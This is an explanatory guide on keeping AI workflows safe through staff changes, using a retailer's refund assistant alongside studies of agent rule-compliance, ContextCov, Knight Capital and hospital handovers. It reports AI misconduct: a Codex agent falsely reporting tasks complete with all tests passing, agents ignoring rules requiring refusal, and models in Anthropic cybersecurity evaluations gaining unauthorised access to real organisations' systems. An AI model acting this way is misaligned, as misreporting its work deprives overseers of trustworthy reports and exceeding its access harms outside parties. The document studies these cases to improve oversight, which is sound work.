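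Whether a rule adds a step or requires the agent to stop may matter more than any of this. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had done the work. None of them followed a rule to refuse the task or hand it off. They opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, but even when the researchers quoted the prohibition word for word, three agents never refused and the fourth refused 10% of the time.

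This is worrying for the refund assistant, because its injury and headphones rules both require the AI to leave a case to someone else. The comparison is probably too harsh, since the coding agents had a task to complete, while a customer-service prompt can make "pass this to the supervisor" a normal outcome. The retailer should test its own prompt on about 50 old messages about injuries. Even if the AI handles all 50 correctly, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

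A clerk who checks the drafts will catch some of what the AI misses. But the retailer shouldn't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how many errors get past both, because a clerk used to seeing a flag on headphones may stop looking for them herself, just as radiologists may come to rely on the AI's marked version of a scan.

Two sensible rules can also conflict. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested four coding agents with a one-page rules file. One rule required a unique key for any operation that someone might repeat, such as a payment, so that repeating it would have no further effect. Another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't mention keys. Three agents kept to the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex required the keys, and its score fell from 99.0%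 to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete with all tests passing when its own tests had passed but fewer than half of the hidden tests had.

Codex had some justification, because the file also included a rule to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Dhuri had not planned the clash, wrote the hidden tests alone and ran each combination once, so the size of the drop does not reliably predict the effect of other rules. Dhuri also examined whether a rules file keeps agents from crossing forbidden boundaries, but the results were inconclusive.

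Contradictory instructions may still matter, because McMillan's finding that a contradiction made no difference covers only one rule and one company's agent. The retailer's prompt might contain both "Answer every message the same day" and "Send no reply about an injury until product safety answers". A clerk can see which should take priority, but two models might decide differently, so the retailer should write the priority into the rule itself.

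### Turning written rules into automatic checks

Some written rules can become software checks without anyone programming each one by hand. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that splits an agent instruction file into separate rules. It keeps the headings above each rule, so that a testing rule for one part of a project isn't applied to the rest. Language models rewrite each rule as a complete statement and then write code to check it. If the agent tries a forbidden command, the software blocks it and displays the rule. Where a rule depends on what a piece of code is for, a model judges the case, and the tool only issues a warning.

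Sharma compared three set-ups on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects. With ContextCov, 88.3% of the finished changes broke none of the rules, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Having a second AI model review the work and send comments made the result worse, at 50.3%.

The 21-point gap probably overstates the tool's benefit. Sharma counted violations with ContextCov's own checks, and only the agents in the ContextCov group could see and correct those violations before the count. Human reviewers agreed with 82.8% of a sample of 384 flags, so about one in six was wrong. When the AI reviewer later judged the finished changes, it found no faults in 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the prompt alone. A model had also generated the instruction files from the projects' existing documents, so the files may not match what the developers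 wanted.

Every violation that remained under ContextCov concerned the code itself, such as its style, and none involved a forbidden command or a breach of the project's structure. This breakdown is more persuasive than the total, and it fits the choice of a technical block for payments, where the software controls the only route to the money. The agents solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% without it, though they took longer, with an average of 422 seconds instead of 328.

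Sharma prefers a check that is too strict, arguing that a developer can override a wrong block, while a missed violation stays in the code unnoticed. ContextCov, for example, turns a rule to use one installation tool into a ban on three others throughout the project. Sharma's argument makes sense for a software agent that can try again, but less so for a customer who has been waiting a week for €30. Two of the rules in *LEANGUARD* are also stricter than the written policy, but the study separately counts the actions they stop. The retailer should likewise count wrongly blocked refunds separately, because otherwise only clerks will know about them.

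### A limit that existed only in the prompt

Sometimes everyone involved believes the system blocks an action when it doesn't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case. The company tests how well its AI models can break into computers, partly in simulated networks that an outside partner provides. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

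Anthropic found the problem in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, with the same partner and the same untrue statement in the prompt.

Staff turnover did not cause this, but a successor can easily end up in the same position. The statement "You have no internet access" describes a guardrail without enforcing it. If the statement is false, it may do more harm than saying nothing, because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them they had access. It also says that testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during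 the tests, and reviewing the records more thoroughly could have exposed the mistake sooner.

The refund assistant's prompt might contain the line "You cannot issue refunds." If IT replaces the key to the order system during the switch to the new payment system, the new key might allow refunds. The prompt and the workflow card would stay the same, so nobody would have a reason to check the key's permissions. A record with no unapproved refunds would be weak evidence that the system blocks them, since the AI may never have tried to issue one.

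The retailer can test whether the system blocks refunds requested by the assistant. Somebody in IT uses the assistant's own key to request a €1 refund on a test order and confirms that the system rejects the request. The owner writes the test date on the card and asks for another test whenever the key or the payment system changes. Checking the permissions on a settings page is quicker, but the page may not show everything a key can do.

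### Why a block still needs a written reason

Once the payment system blocks every refund over €100, the limit stays in force when staff leave, and a new clerk can't exceed it, even without knowing it exists. A workflow card therefore adds little for that clerk on that rule.

But somebody can always change the software. Suppose the refund assistant's new owner notices the clerks spending an hour a day copying approved amounts into the payment system. She asks IT for a key that lets the AI pay refunds directly, and IT sees no reason to refuse. She has made the same mistake as the successor who deleted the line about headphones, but the consequences are worse because errors can now reach customers' bank accounts before anyone sees them. She won't find evidence that the old key was necessary, because it prevented the errors that would have shown why.

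Sharma argues that blocking an action improves the project because someone must then either correct the action or update the instructions. This is true only if that person knows what the rule is for. ContextCov stores each rule's original wording beside the code that enforces it, so a developer can see what the check blocks, but the wording often leaves out the reason. One of Sharma's examples simply forbids a particular command, and a newcomer blocked by that rule four times in a morning may decide it is out of date.

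The retailer should therefore put the reason for the block in a comment beside the setting, because an administrator in the finance department is unlikely to open the refund team's card before changing it. The comment could read "No employee should give away more than €100 alone. Ask the refund assistant's owner before changing this." The message a clerk sees when the system refuses a payment can include the same reason and the name of the person to ask.

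## Writing the runbook for stopping and recovering

When the payment system refuses a €140 refund, the clerk can read the reason and knows whom to ask. She has much less to go on if the AI's drafts go wrong while every refund stays under the €100 limit. The workflow card lists the conditions for stopping the workflow, but not how to stop it, which customers to contact, or what to do about that afternoon's refunds. Those instructions belong in a runbook, which sets out the steps for handling one specific event.

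A clerk can read the card on a quiet morning. She will probably open the runbook only when something is already going wrong, and she may never have met the event before. Stress affects attention and recall, as *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* points out, so the runbook shouldn't rely on her remembering anything. *The anatomy of a great playbook entry*, an engineer's blog post, recommends writing for a person woken at 3 a.m. by a system they barely understand. ("Playbook" is another word for a runbook.)

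### The parts, in the order an operator needs them

A runbook should open with its trigger, described as something an operator can see. For example, "Two drafts in one day refund an item the customer has kept" is a better trigger than "The model has changed", because the AI provider may update the model without the clerks noticing.

Next, the runbook gives the first safe action, which should limit the harm at once, require nobody's permission and do little damage if the alarm is false. For the clerks, this means they stop approving drafts. Google's *On-Call* describes the same order, with engineers reducing the effect on users before they fix the cause.

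Stopping the workflow itself takes more preparation. The runbook has to list every scheduled run and every key or account the workflow uses, where to switch each one off, and who has access to do so. If staff withdraw the key as well as pausing the schedule, they also stop any job that nobody remembered to list. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises companies that suspect a break-in to revoke credentials, freeze queues and preserve logs and conversation histories. The retailer also needs those records after an ordinary fault, to help find the affected customers.

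Some companies can buy a single switch for this step, such as the ServiceNow product described in Fortune (2026), which can pause or stop any agent in a company. This could save time, particularly since stopping one AI system may mean halting several workflows at once, as experts told Digital Today. But a clerk still has to know when to ask for the switch and who may press it, and staff still have to find the customers who received the wrong amount.

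The runbook then lists whom to tell, with a phone number and a deputy for each person. It should also put one person in charge and have somebody write down what the team does and when. Google's *Incident Response* likewise recommends a clear line of command and a working record.

The runbook then explains how to search for affected cases and how to do the work by hand. OpenAI's *Activator Labs 101 participant workbook* (2026) asks builders to define a fallback path for when a workflow can't proceed safely, and to identify who has authority to pause or retire it. The runbook also needs to name who may restart the workflow. Any operator should be able to stop the refund assistant, but only the owner should restart it, because an unnecessary stop wastes a few hours while a premature restart repeats the harm. For a high-risk system such as the applicant screening, the law will also require that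 people be able to intervene.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that companies should specify recovery when they deploy an agent instead of improvising after an incident. The retailer did not do this, so it should at least write the runbook before the builder leaves, because she knows where the scheduled jobs are.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. The program was conventional software, not modern AI. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The order does not blame staff turnover, but several of the failures involved things that somebody at Knight had once known.

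The program split customers' orders into smaller ones. Knight had stopped using the program's Power Peg feature in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched the old feature on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

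On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9.30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw shares piling up in one account, but the monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, so they had to know the limit already. Engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and new orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

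In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

| What went wrong | A runbook line that would have addressed it |
|---|---|
| Unused code stayed on the servers for nine years | When retiring a feature, delete its code from every server. If any must stay, retest it after each change. |
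| The new code reached seven of eight servers | Tick off each of the eight servers after copying the code. |
| Nobody checked the technician's work | A second technician compares all eight servers with the release before it goes live. |
| Nobody acted on 97 emails | If any error message names the order program, the duty engineer delays the launch until somebody explains it. |
| Staff had to know the account's limit | If this account exceeds $2 million, disconnect the program from the market. |
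| Engineers made changes while it was trading | Disconnect first. Change no code until trading has stopped. |

The first four lines belong in runbooks for retiring and releasing software, and the last two in an emergency runbook. The SEC concluded that a simple written double-check could have prevented the events, and that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. These lines are easier to write with hindsight, though, and Knight's staff might have skipped them on a busy day.

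A runbook would also have been too slow on its own. At the average rate of loss, Knight would still have lost about $50 million if an engineer had taken five minutes to read it and disconnect the program. The SEC therefore also faulted Knight for lacking automatic limits. The retailer's refund assistant is slower, at 2,000 cases a month or about 95 per working day, so a person who reacts within minutes can prevent most of the harm.

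The engineers' mistake looks less like carelessness, because undoing a recent change is usually sensible. Google recommends doing so promptly if it is safe. At Knight this wasn't safe, because the old code was still there and incoming orders still carried the setting that activated it. The retailer could have a similar problem if it went back to an earlier model after rewriting the prompt for the new one. It should stop the drafts first, then consider going back.

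### How much a written runbook helps

The *Introduction* to Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book on keeping large computer systems running, estimates that recording good practice in a playbook makes repairs roughly three times as fast as "winging it". The estimate is based on engineering experience, not an experiment, and the chapter gives no data. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the chapter credits the "practiced" engineer with a playbook, and teams that write playbooks may also practise more. The estimate is also old, and the book now has a completely rewritten edition.

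Better evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can stage the same emergency many times. In one experiment summarised in *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, surgical teams in simulated crises missed 6% of lifesaving steps with a checklist and 23% without one. In another, a written aid reduced missed steps from 33% to 10%.

A trial in ordinary clinics was less encouraging. Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*) ran 100 simulated emergencies at 22 Swedish primary care centres and randomly gave some teams checklists. Teams with checklists were faster at only one of ten treatments, giving sugar or a hormone that raises blood sugar (632 seconds instead of 756). With ten comparisons, even that may be due to chance. Staff also had trouble with their own equipment. They used the adrenaline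 injector wrongly on 28 of 37 occasions and struggled to find the glucose in 9 of 49 simulations.

Teams took a median of 186 seconds to give oxygen in the first emergency and 96 seconds in the second, after feedback and a chance to practise with the equipment. The two emergencies were different, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a supervisor who has read "pause the drafting job" but has never opened that settings page is in much the same position as a nurse who has a checklist but is unfamiliar with the injector.

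### The refund assistant's runbook

Suppose the AI provider updates the model on a Tuesday. When a customer returns a €45 kettle and keeps the €40 toaster from the same order, the new version drafts a refund of €85 instead of €45. The payment system allows it because it is under €100. On Thursday a clerk notices her second draft with this error. The card's stop conditions don't include wrong amounts, so the retailer should add them and write a runbook like this one. The times in the runbook start when she notices that second draft.

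| Step | Time | Who | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At once | Clerk | Approve no more drafts. Tell the duty supervisor and the other clerks to do the same. |
| 2 | 5 minutes | Duty supervisor | Start a log with the time and the order numbers. Take charge until the owner does. |
| 3 | 10 minutes | Duty supervisor | Switch off drafting in the shared account and pause the scheduled job. Add a test message to the queue and check that no draft appears. |
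| 4 | 15 minutes | Duty supervisor | Ring the owner, then IT and finance. If the owner doesn't answer within five minutes, ring the deputy. |
| 5 | 30 minutes | IT | Withdraw the assistant's key to the order system. Save the drafts, prompt, settings, model version and logs before anyone changes them. |
| 6 | 30 minutes | Finance | Hold approved refunds that have not yet left the bank account. |
| 7 | 2 hours | Finance and duty supervisor | List every refund since the update. If nobody knows the date, go back to the last full check. Compare each payment with the price of the items returned. |
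| 8 | From 2 hours | Clerks | Work by hand from the refund policy and order record. Forward reported injuries first, then take the oldest cases. |
| 9 | Next working day | Owner and finance | Pay customers who received too little. Decide whether to ask for overpayments back, and approve one letter for clerks to use. |
| 10 | When the tests pass | Owner | Run old cases with known answers, including part-returns, headphones and injuries. If the drafts are right, have IT restore the key and restart drafting. A supervisor checks every draft on the first day. |

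The duty supervisor can carry out steps 2 to 4 without knowing why the drafts are wrong. The steps for stopping the workflow should be exact, down to the name of the button. *The anatomy of a great playbook entry* cautions against giving exact repair steps, but that caution makes sense for the diagnosis, since the next fault will probably have a different cause.

In step 7, a spot check would be a poor substitute for comparing every payment. If the model gets 5% of refunds wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a 36% chance of containing no errors. The comparison should also include customers who were refused a refund, because they may never complain.

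### Drills for three common failures

A runbook can look complete and still fail at step 3 because the duty supervisor's login doesn't let her pause the job. The builder could always pause it, so nobody noticed the problem. To test for this, the owner picks a quiet hour and asks whoever is on duty to use her own login and actually press the button that stops drafting, while somebody times her. The owner then replaces the estimated time in the runbook with the measured one.

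Few companies seem to do this. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy, and only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. Asked how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% didn't know. Some of them work in jobs where they wouldn't be expected to know, so this doesn't show that their companies couldn't stop one quickly.

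Another common failure is that the named contact has left. The number may go unanswered, or reach a successor who has never heard of the refund assistant. Once a month, someone outside the team should ring every number in the runbook without warning, at least once outside office hours. An automatic reply doesn't count as an answer, and each person who picks up should be able to explain what they would do and whether they may decide it alone.

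The hardest failure to repair is that nobody can still do the work by hand. Skills for rare crises fade, as *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* notes of surgical teams, and a clerk hired after the AI arrived may never have written a refund decision herself. One morning every few months, each clerk should therefore handle ten real refunds without the AI, and a supervisor should check the decisions before anyone pays. The retailer can use the times to estimate how many refunds the team could handle in a day:

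clerks × hours per clerk × 60 ÷ minutes per refund

If five clerks each spend six hours a day on refunds and each refund takes 12 minutes, they can handle 150 a day, well above the usual 95. If they are out of practice and each refund takes 20 minutes, they can handle only 90, and a backlog grows. Two clerks could handle only 60, even if they were in practice.

A retailer that has let most of its clerks go can't replace them during an incident, when customers waiting for refunds need somebody the same day. The chief executive of the payments company Klarna said in 2025 that putting too much weight on cost had lowered the quality of its customer service, and that it would invest in human support (Fortune, 2025). Klarna had no such breakdown, so it could make that change over months.

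Teams can rehearse the decisions with less effort by talking through an invented incident. Google has engineers role-play recent failures in its "Wheel of Misfortune" exercise. These discussions are a good way to find out whether a clerk would recognise the sign or whether two managers both think they are in charge. They won't reveal that a login doesn't work, so the retailer needs the practical drills too.

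A drill can also cause an incident. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend recovery test with test data, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data on Monday morning. The SEC put the loss at nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The retailer's drills should therefore end with somebody deleting the test messages, restoring the key and schedule, and checking the first real draft before the clerks go back to work.

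## Handing the workflow to a new operator

The retailer should run its first stop drill while the builder of the refund assistant still works there, because she can explain whatever goes wrong. Most of the handover also depends on her, and two people will replace her. The customer service manager will become workflow owner, as the card states, and a new clerk will take over the refund cases the builder handled herself. The retailer could spread the handover over the ten working days the builder has left.

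| Day | Step | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the new owner, the deputy and the clerk | Their names are in the inventory and they have time set aside |
| 2–3 | Move accounts, keys and scheduled jobs | The new owner can change and stop the workflow without the builder's login |
| 4 | Walk through the card | The clerk has explained every guardrail back to the builder |
| 5 | The clerk watches the builder | He can usually predict what she will do with the next case |
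| 6–8 | The clerk runs cases and the builder watches | She has gone a full day without stepping in |
| 9 | Transfer test | The owner has scored it and corrected the card |
| 10 | Record acceptance | The owner and the clerk have signed |

The successor has to be a named person, not "the refund team", because a specific person must be responsible for answering calls and refusing requests. The steps that only the builder can do come early in the handover, in case she puts in less effort in her last week.

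### Moving ownership and credentials

The refund assistant's instructions are now in the team's shared account, but the builder may still be the account's only administrator, pay for it with her own card, or receive its error messages in her own mailbox. The manager can find any of these problems by doing the builder's tasks herself while the builder sits beside her and touches nothing. She logs in, changes a word in the instructions and changes it back, then pauses and restarts the scheduled job.

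IT should issue a new key to the order system instead of passing on the old one, because the builder may have left copies of the old key elsewhere. The new key needs the same narrow permissions. IT cancels the old key only after checking that drafting works with the new key and that the system still rejects a test refund. Any forgotten job that used the old key will then fail, so it is much better to cancel the key while the builder can still say what the job was.

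On some platforms, the previous owner loses all access to an agent as soon as it is transferred. According to Microsoft, this happens when an administrator gives an agent in Microsoft 365 a new owner, who can then edit or delete it and open the files the previous owner uploaded. The builder would then have to explain the agent from the new owner's screen, which helps because the new owner gets to operate it. Microsoft supports the transfer only for agents made with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio, so a company may have to rebuild others. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft also requires the new owner to have a licence and belong to the environment that holds the agent. IT should arrange both before the day of the transfer.

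The manager should then tell finance, product safety and IT that she is the owner. The card relies on finance warning the owner before it replaces the payment system, and the warning won't reach her if finance sends it to the builder's old address.

### Walking through the card and practising

The clerk reads the card alone, and then the builder goes through it with him, with a real case for each guardrail. He explains each guardrail back to her. He could repeat "refunds above €100 go to the supervisor" without understanding it, so she might ask what he would do with a €70 refund and a €40 voucher on the same order.

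Next the new operator watches the outgoing operator work. Before she acts on a case, he says what he would do. If they differ, either he has missed something on the card or she is using a rule that isn't on it. If the rule is missing, she has a last chance to write it down. Then he does the work while she watches. She keeps quiet unless a mistake is about to reach a customer, and notes every time she has to step in.

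A new clerk is unlikely to meet the rare cases during observed practice. About 10 in 2,000 messages involve an injury, so a clerk who handled 60 cases under observation would have only a 26% chance of seeing one, even if the duty supervisor removed none in the morning. The builder therefore has to bring old cases to the practice sessions.

Documents alone seem to be a poor substitute for this. In *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows*, Sadik, Joublin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 14 student teams that build rovers for a yearly competition and lose many of their members between seasons. Thirteen teams used documents in the handover, 11 used coaching and nine used hands-on sessions. No team called knowledge transfer easy. Teams often found the reasons for a design missing, so newcomers had to work them out from the finished machine. The survey doesn't compare how well the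 methods worked, but a clerk can't work out the reason for the headphones rule from the prompt.

### What hospitals learned about handovers

Doctors hand patients over at every change of shift, so researchers can count what goes wrong. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced a programme called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats back the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm that an error caused, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient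 before and after the change.

The study compared each hospital before and after it introduced I-PASS. Nurses looked for errors for six months, the hospital introduced the programme over the next six, and the nurses looked again during the same months of the following year. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so any benefit from better prescribing software, for example, would also look like an effect of I-PASS.

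Starmer and colleagues think the programme is the most likely cause, partly because unpreventable harm hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions). This suggests that the nurses had not just become less thorough at finding harm. But better software would also have left unpreventable harm unchanged, so the steady rate does little to rule out other improvements in care.

Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors clearly fell at only six. At one hospital, errors dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall fall would have been about 17%.

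Even if I-PASS caused the whole improvement, we can't attribute it to the form alone. Doctors in training attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play session, and were given a computer course. Senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback, and a poster campaign publicised the programme. Every hospital received all of these together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

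A German trial came closer to testing a form by itself. Doctors on seven intensive care wards received a handover checklist on a tablet with brief instructions, according to *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not differ significantly from those in periods when the tablet showed a checklist on other matters. The trial was a pilot and could have missed a real benefit, but it does not support the idea that a good form is enough.

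AHRQ concludes, with moderate certainty, that I-PASS probably improves patients' outcomes, but notes that nearly all the favourable evidence comes from the programme's developers and that neither of the two randomised trials found a significant effect on patients. In one of them, Parent, LaGrone and colleagues' *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* (2018), intensive care units at a single institution adopted a version of I-PASS at randomly chosen times. Staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but the trial found no link with shorter stays, less time on a ventilator or fewer patients needing a breathing tube again. These measures could miss some errors, because a misunderstanding at handover can easily lead to a wrong dose without keeping anyone in hospital longer.

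The developers later took the programme to 32 hospitals with 18 months of outside coaching. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports that harm from poor handovers fell by 47%. This study had no comparison group either, and the participating doctors reported the harm themselves. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that provides I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to independent statisticians. After months of coaching, doctors still did not reliably include all five parts in a third of the spoken handovers that observers watched.

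A doctor who is unsure after a handover can often ring the colleague from the previous shift, who had much the same training. The refund clerk won't be able to ring the builder, because she will have left. But she and the clerk have several days for the handover, while doctors have two and a half minutes. If the two of them have an hour to spare, they should probably use it for the clerk to explain the rules back and for the builder to watch him work, rather than for improving the card's layout.

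### The transfer test

On day nine the builder stops helping and the clerk takes the transfer test using only the documents. Collab365 suggests one normal case and one awkward one. The retailer needs more because its card has six guardrails and several reasons to stop the whole workflow. It can take old cases, change the names and put them in a test queue that can't send money or replies. The test cases might include these.

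| Case | What the clerk should do |
|---|---|
| An unused €45 lamp, returned on time, with a correct draft | Approve |
| A customer writes in capitals that the shop is a disgrace, and wants €25 back for a late parcel; the draft is correct | Approve |
| A €75 refund and a €40 voucher for the same order | Pass to the supervisor |
| A €30 toaster that "gives me a tingle when I touch it" | Forward to product safety; send nothing |
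| €60 headphones, "only tried on once" | Pass to the supervisor |
| A draft that gives another customer's address | Stop all drafting and call the owner |
| A colleague playing the head of sales asks for a quick €250 approval | Refuse and refer him to the owner |

The angry customer case tests whether a clerk reacts to tone instead of facts. The owner should count normal cases wrongly held as well as stop cases missed, because a clerk who stopped everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

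The builder can watch but mustn't answer questions or react. Afterwards she asks what the clerk had to guess, what he would have done if she had been away, and which parts seemed unclear or unsafe. Even correct guesses matter. If he sent the toaster to product safety because his aunt once had a bad shock, a clerk without that experience might send it elsewhere.

### How little a short test proves

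Suppose a clerk catches 80% of stop cases. This is a poor rate, since he would miss two of every ten injury reports that reached him in the queue. If the cases are independent, his probability of catching all of them in a test with *n* stop cases is 0.8ⁿ. This is 41% with four stop cases and 11% with ten. The test needs at least 14 to bring it below 5%.

| Share of stop cases the clerk really catches | Passes 4 of 4 | Passes 10 of 10 | Passes 14 of 14 | Stop cases needed to bring this below 5% |
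|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 4% | 14 |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 23% | 29 |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 49% | 59 |

A short test is a good way to identify somebody who has hardly understood the card, but it can't distinguish a clerk who catches 90% of stop cases from one who catches nearly all of them. A test with 59 stop cases among a realistic number of normal ones would take days.

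Demanding a perfect score creates the opposite problem, because a clerk who catches 98% of stop cases would still miss at least one of 14 about a quarter of the time. Looking into every miss makes more sense than failing the clerk automatically, but a clerk who misses an injury should not work alone until he has passed new cases of that kind.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, and in practice they probably come in groups. A clerk who thinks that "injury" means only a burn or a cut will catch every burn but miss every report of a tingle from a toaster, so 14 burn cases would not reveal his misunderstanding. The owner therefore has to spread the stop cases over the guardrails. But then each guardrail gets only two or three, and a clerk who catches 80% of one kind will catch both of two cases 64% of the time.

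People also do better when they know they are being tested. A clerk taking a test looks for traps, especially if half the cases are traps, but in the real queue he may go a month without seeing an injury case. The retailer can partly correct for this by telling him that it will add invented stop cases to his ordinary work, then slipping in two a week. Over seven weeks, he will see another 14 without knowing when to expect them.

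### Finding out why somebody failed

Suppose the clerk simply refunds the €30 toaster. The builder can hand him the card and ask which line applies. If he can't find one, or finds the line on electric shock but says he didn't think a tingle counted, the fault may be in the document. A colleague from another department can settle this by reading the same line and the customer's message. If she also thinks a tingle is not a shock, the owner should add "tingle" to the card as an example of one.

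If the new operator knows that a tingle counts and still missed it, the builder should look at how he worked. Perhaps he read the AI's friendly draft first and only skimmed the message, or didn't know how to forward a case and hoped it wouldn't matter. Both are training failures that more text on the card won't fix. He needs to practise the step with someone watching.

The new clerk is the most likely cause of missed stop cases only when the card is clear to others, he has practised, and he keeps missing cases that other new clerks catch. Even then, the owner should check whether the queue leaves him too little time, such as forty seconds a case. One test is weak evidence, because a clerk who catches 95% of stop cases on average will still miss two or more out of 14 about 15% of the time.

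Collab365 advises repairing the workflow before blaming the user. This is the right order because a vague line on the card will mislead every later clerk, while one clerk's mistakes affect only his own cases. After any repair, the clerk needs new test cases because he will remember the old ones.

Some failures can't be fixed. If the newcomer can't tell a suspicious run of missing parcels from an ordinary one, and the clerk with nine years in the job can't explain how she does it, the retailer should keep the clerk in the process as a reviewer. The workflow will then depend on her, and the inventory should record this dependence.

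### Authority to stop

Suppose the clerk passes the test, and in his second week a draft arrives with another customer's address in it. The rule on the card is to stop all drafting. But that would leave five clerks working by hand on a busy afternoon, and his own manager owns the workflow, so he corrects the address, approves the reply and decides to mention it tomorrow. A written test would have shown only that he knew the rule.

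AHRQ quotes a definition of handover as the transfer of information "along with authority and responsibility". Information is the easiest of the three to put on a workflow card. Authority is harder because it depends on how colleagues react when someone uses it, which a new operator has not yet seen. Collab365 advises against sharing a workflow if its users lack the authority its stop rule requires.

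There is some evidence that a fixed handover procedure helps junior staff. *Standardization improves postoperative patient handoff experience for junior clinicians* (2020) examined a structured handover of heart patients from the operating theatre to intensive care. Afterwards, staff reported more psychological safety, meaning they felt able to take part without fear of being punished or judged. The gain was greatest among junior clinicians. The study measured how staff felt, so it doesn't show whether a junior nurse would interrupt a surgeon.

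Unlike a card, the manager can tell the head of sales and the other clerks, with the newcomer in the room, that he may stop the drafts without asking anyone. She can also have him press the stop button in a drill, so that his first time is not in an emergency. Sooner or later he will stop the workflow unnecessarily, and when he does, she should thank him and restart it. If she makes a sarcastic remark about the lost afternoon, the whole team will learn that stopping the workflow is unwelcome, whatever the card says.

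This authority belongs in the record of acceptance. The record can be half a page with the version of the card, the test results, the cases the clerk may not yet handle alone, and a sentence saying that he may stop the workflow and that nobody will hold an honest false alarm against him. He and the manager both sign, and either must be free to refuse, because a signature the clerk couldn't withhold wouldn't show that he understands the workflow. If he says he doesn't understand the courier rule, the retailer learns of the gap while the builder is still there to fix it.

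### When the builder leaves without notice

Sometimes there isn't time for a ten-day handover. If the builder had fallen seriously ill before anyone had interviewed her or written the card, the retailer would need a shorter procedure, which would have to start by pausing any actions it could not undo.

The agent that emails claims to suppliers should stop sending, and the screening system should stop rejecting applicants. The refund assistant only writes drafts, so its risky step is the clerk's approval. The manager could let the drafts continue but have a supervisor read each customer's message before any refund or reply goes out. At two minutes each, 95 cases take a little over three hours a day, which the retailer can sustain for a week or two.

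IT should lock the builder's account rather than delete it, because the account may hold the only copy of the instructions. In Microsoft 365, deleting an agent permanently removes it and its files, whereas an administrator can later unblock a blocked agent. However, Microsoft says that blocking an agent made in SharePoint or Foundry, two other Microsoft products, affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, so somebody has to check whether the agent still runs elsewhere.

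The workflow also needs an owner the same day. *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (Pentyala, 2026) describes a Microsoft rule that finds ownerless agents made with Agent Builder and reassigns them in bulk to the previous owner's manager. The rule is quick and gives somebody the access to stop the agents. But a manager who receives twelve agents she has never seen is an owner in name only, and the rule may do harm if it removes them from the list of orphaned agents before anyone has looked at them. She should open each one and block any whose purpose she can't establish.

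Next the retailer has to reconstruct the constraints. The old prompts and rejected drafts will help, and according to Microsoft, a new owner with the right privilege in Copilot Studio can read all of an agent's past transcripts. Transcripts won't include the messages that the builder took out of the queue, but somebody can find those by comparing last month's customer messages with the ones for which the AI drafted replies. For example, if customers sent 2,000 messages, the AI drafted replies to 1,990, and the other ten all mention an injury, the retailer can infer that the builder had an unwritten rule to keep injury messages from the AI.

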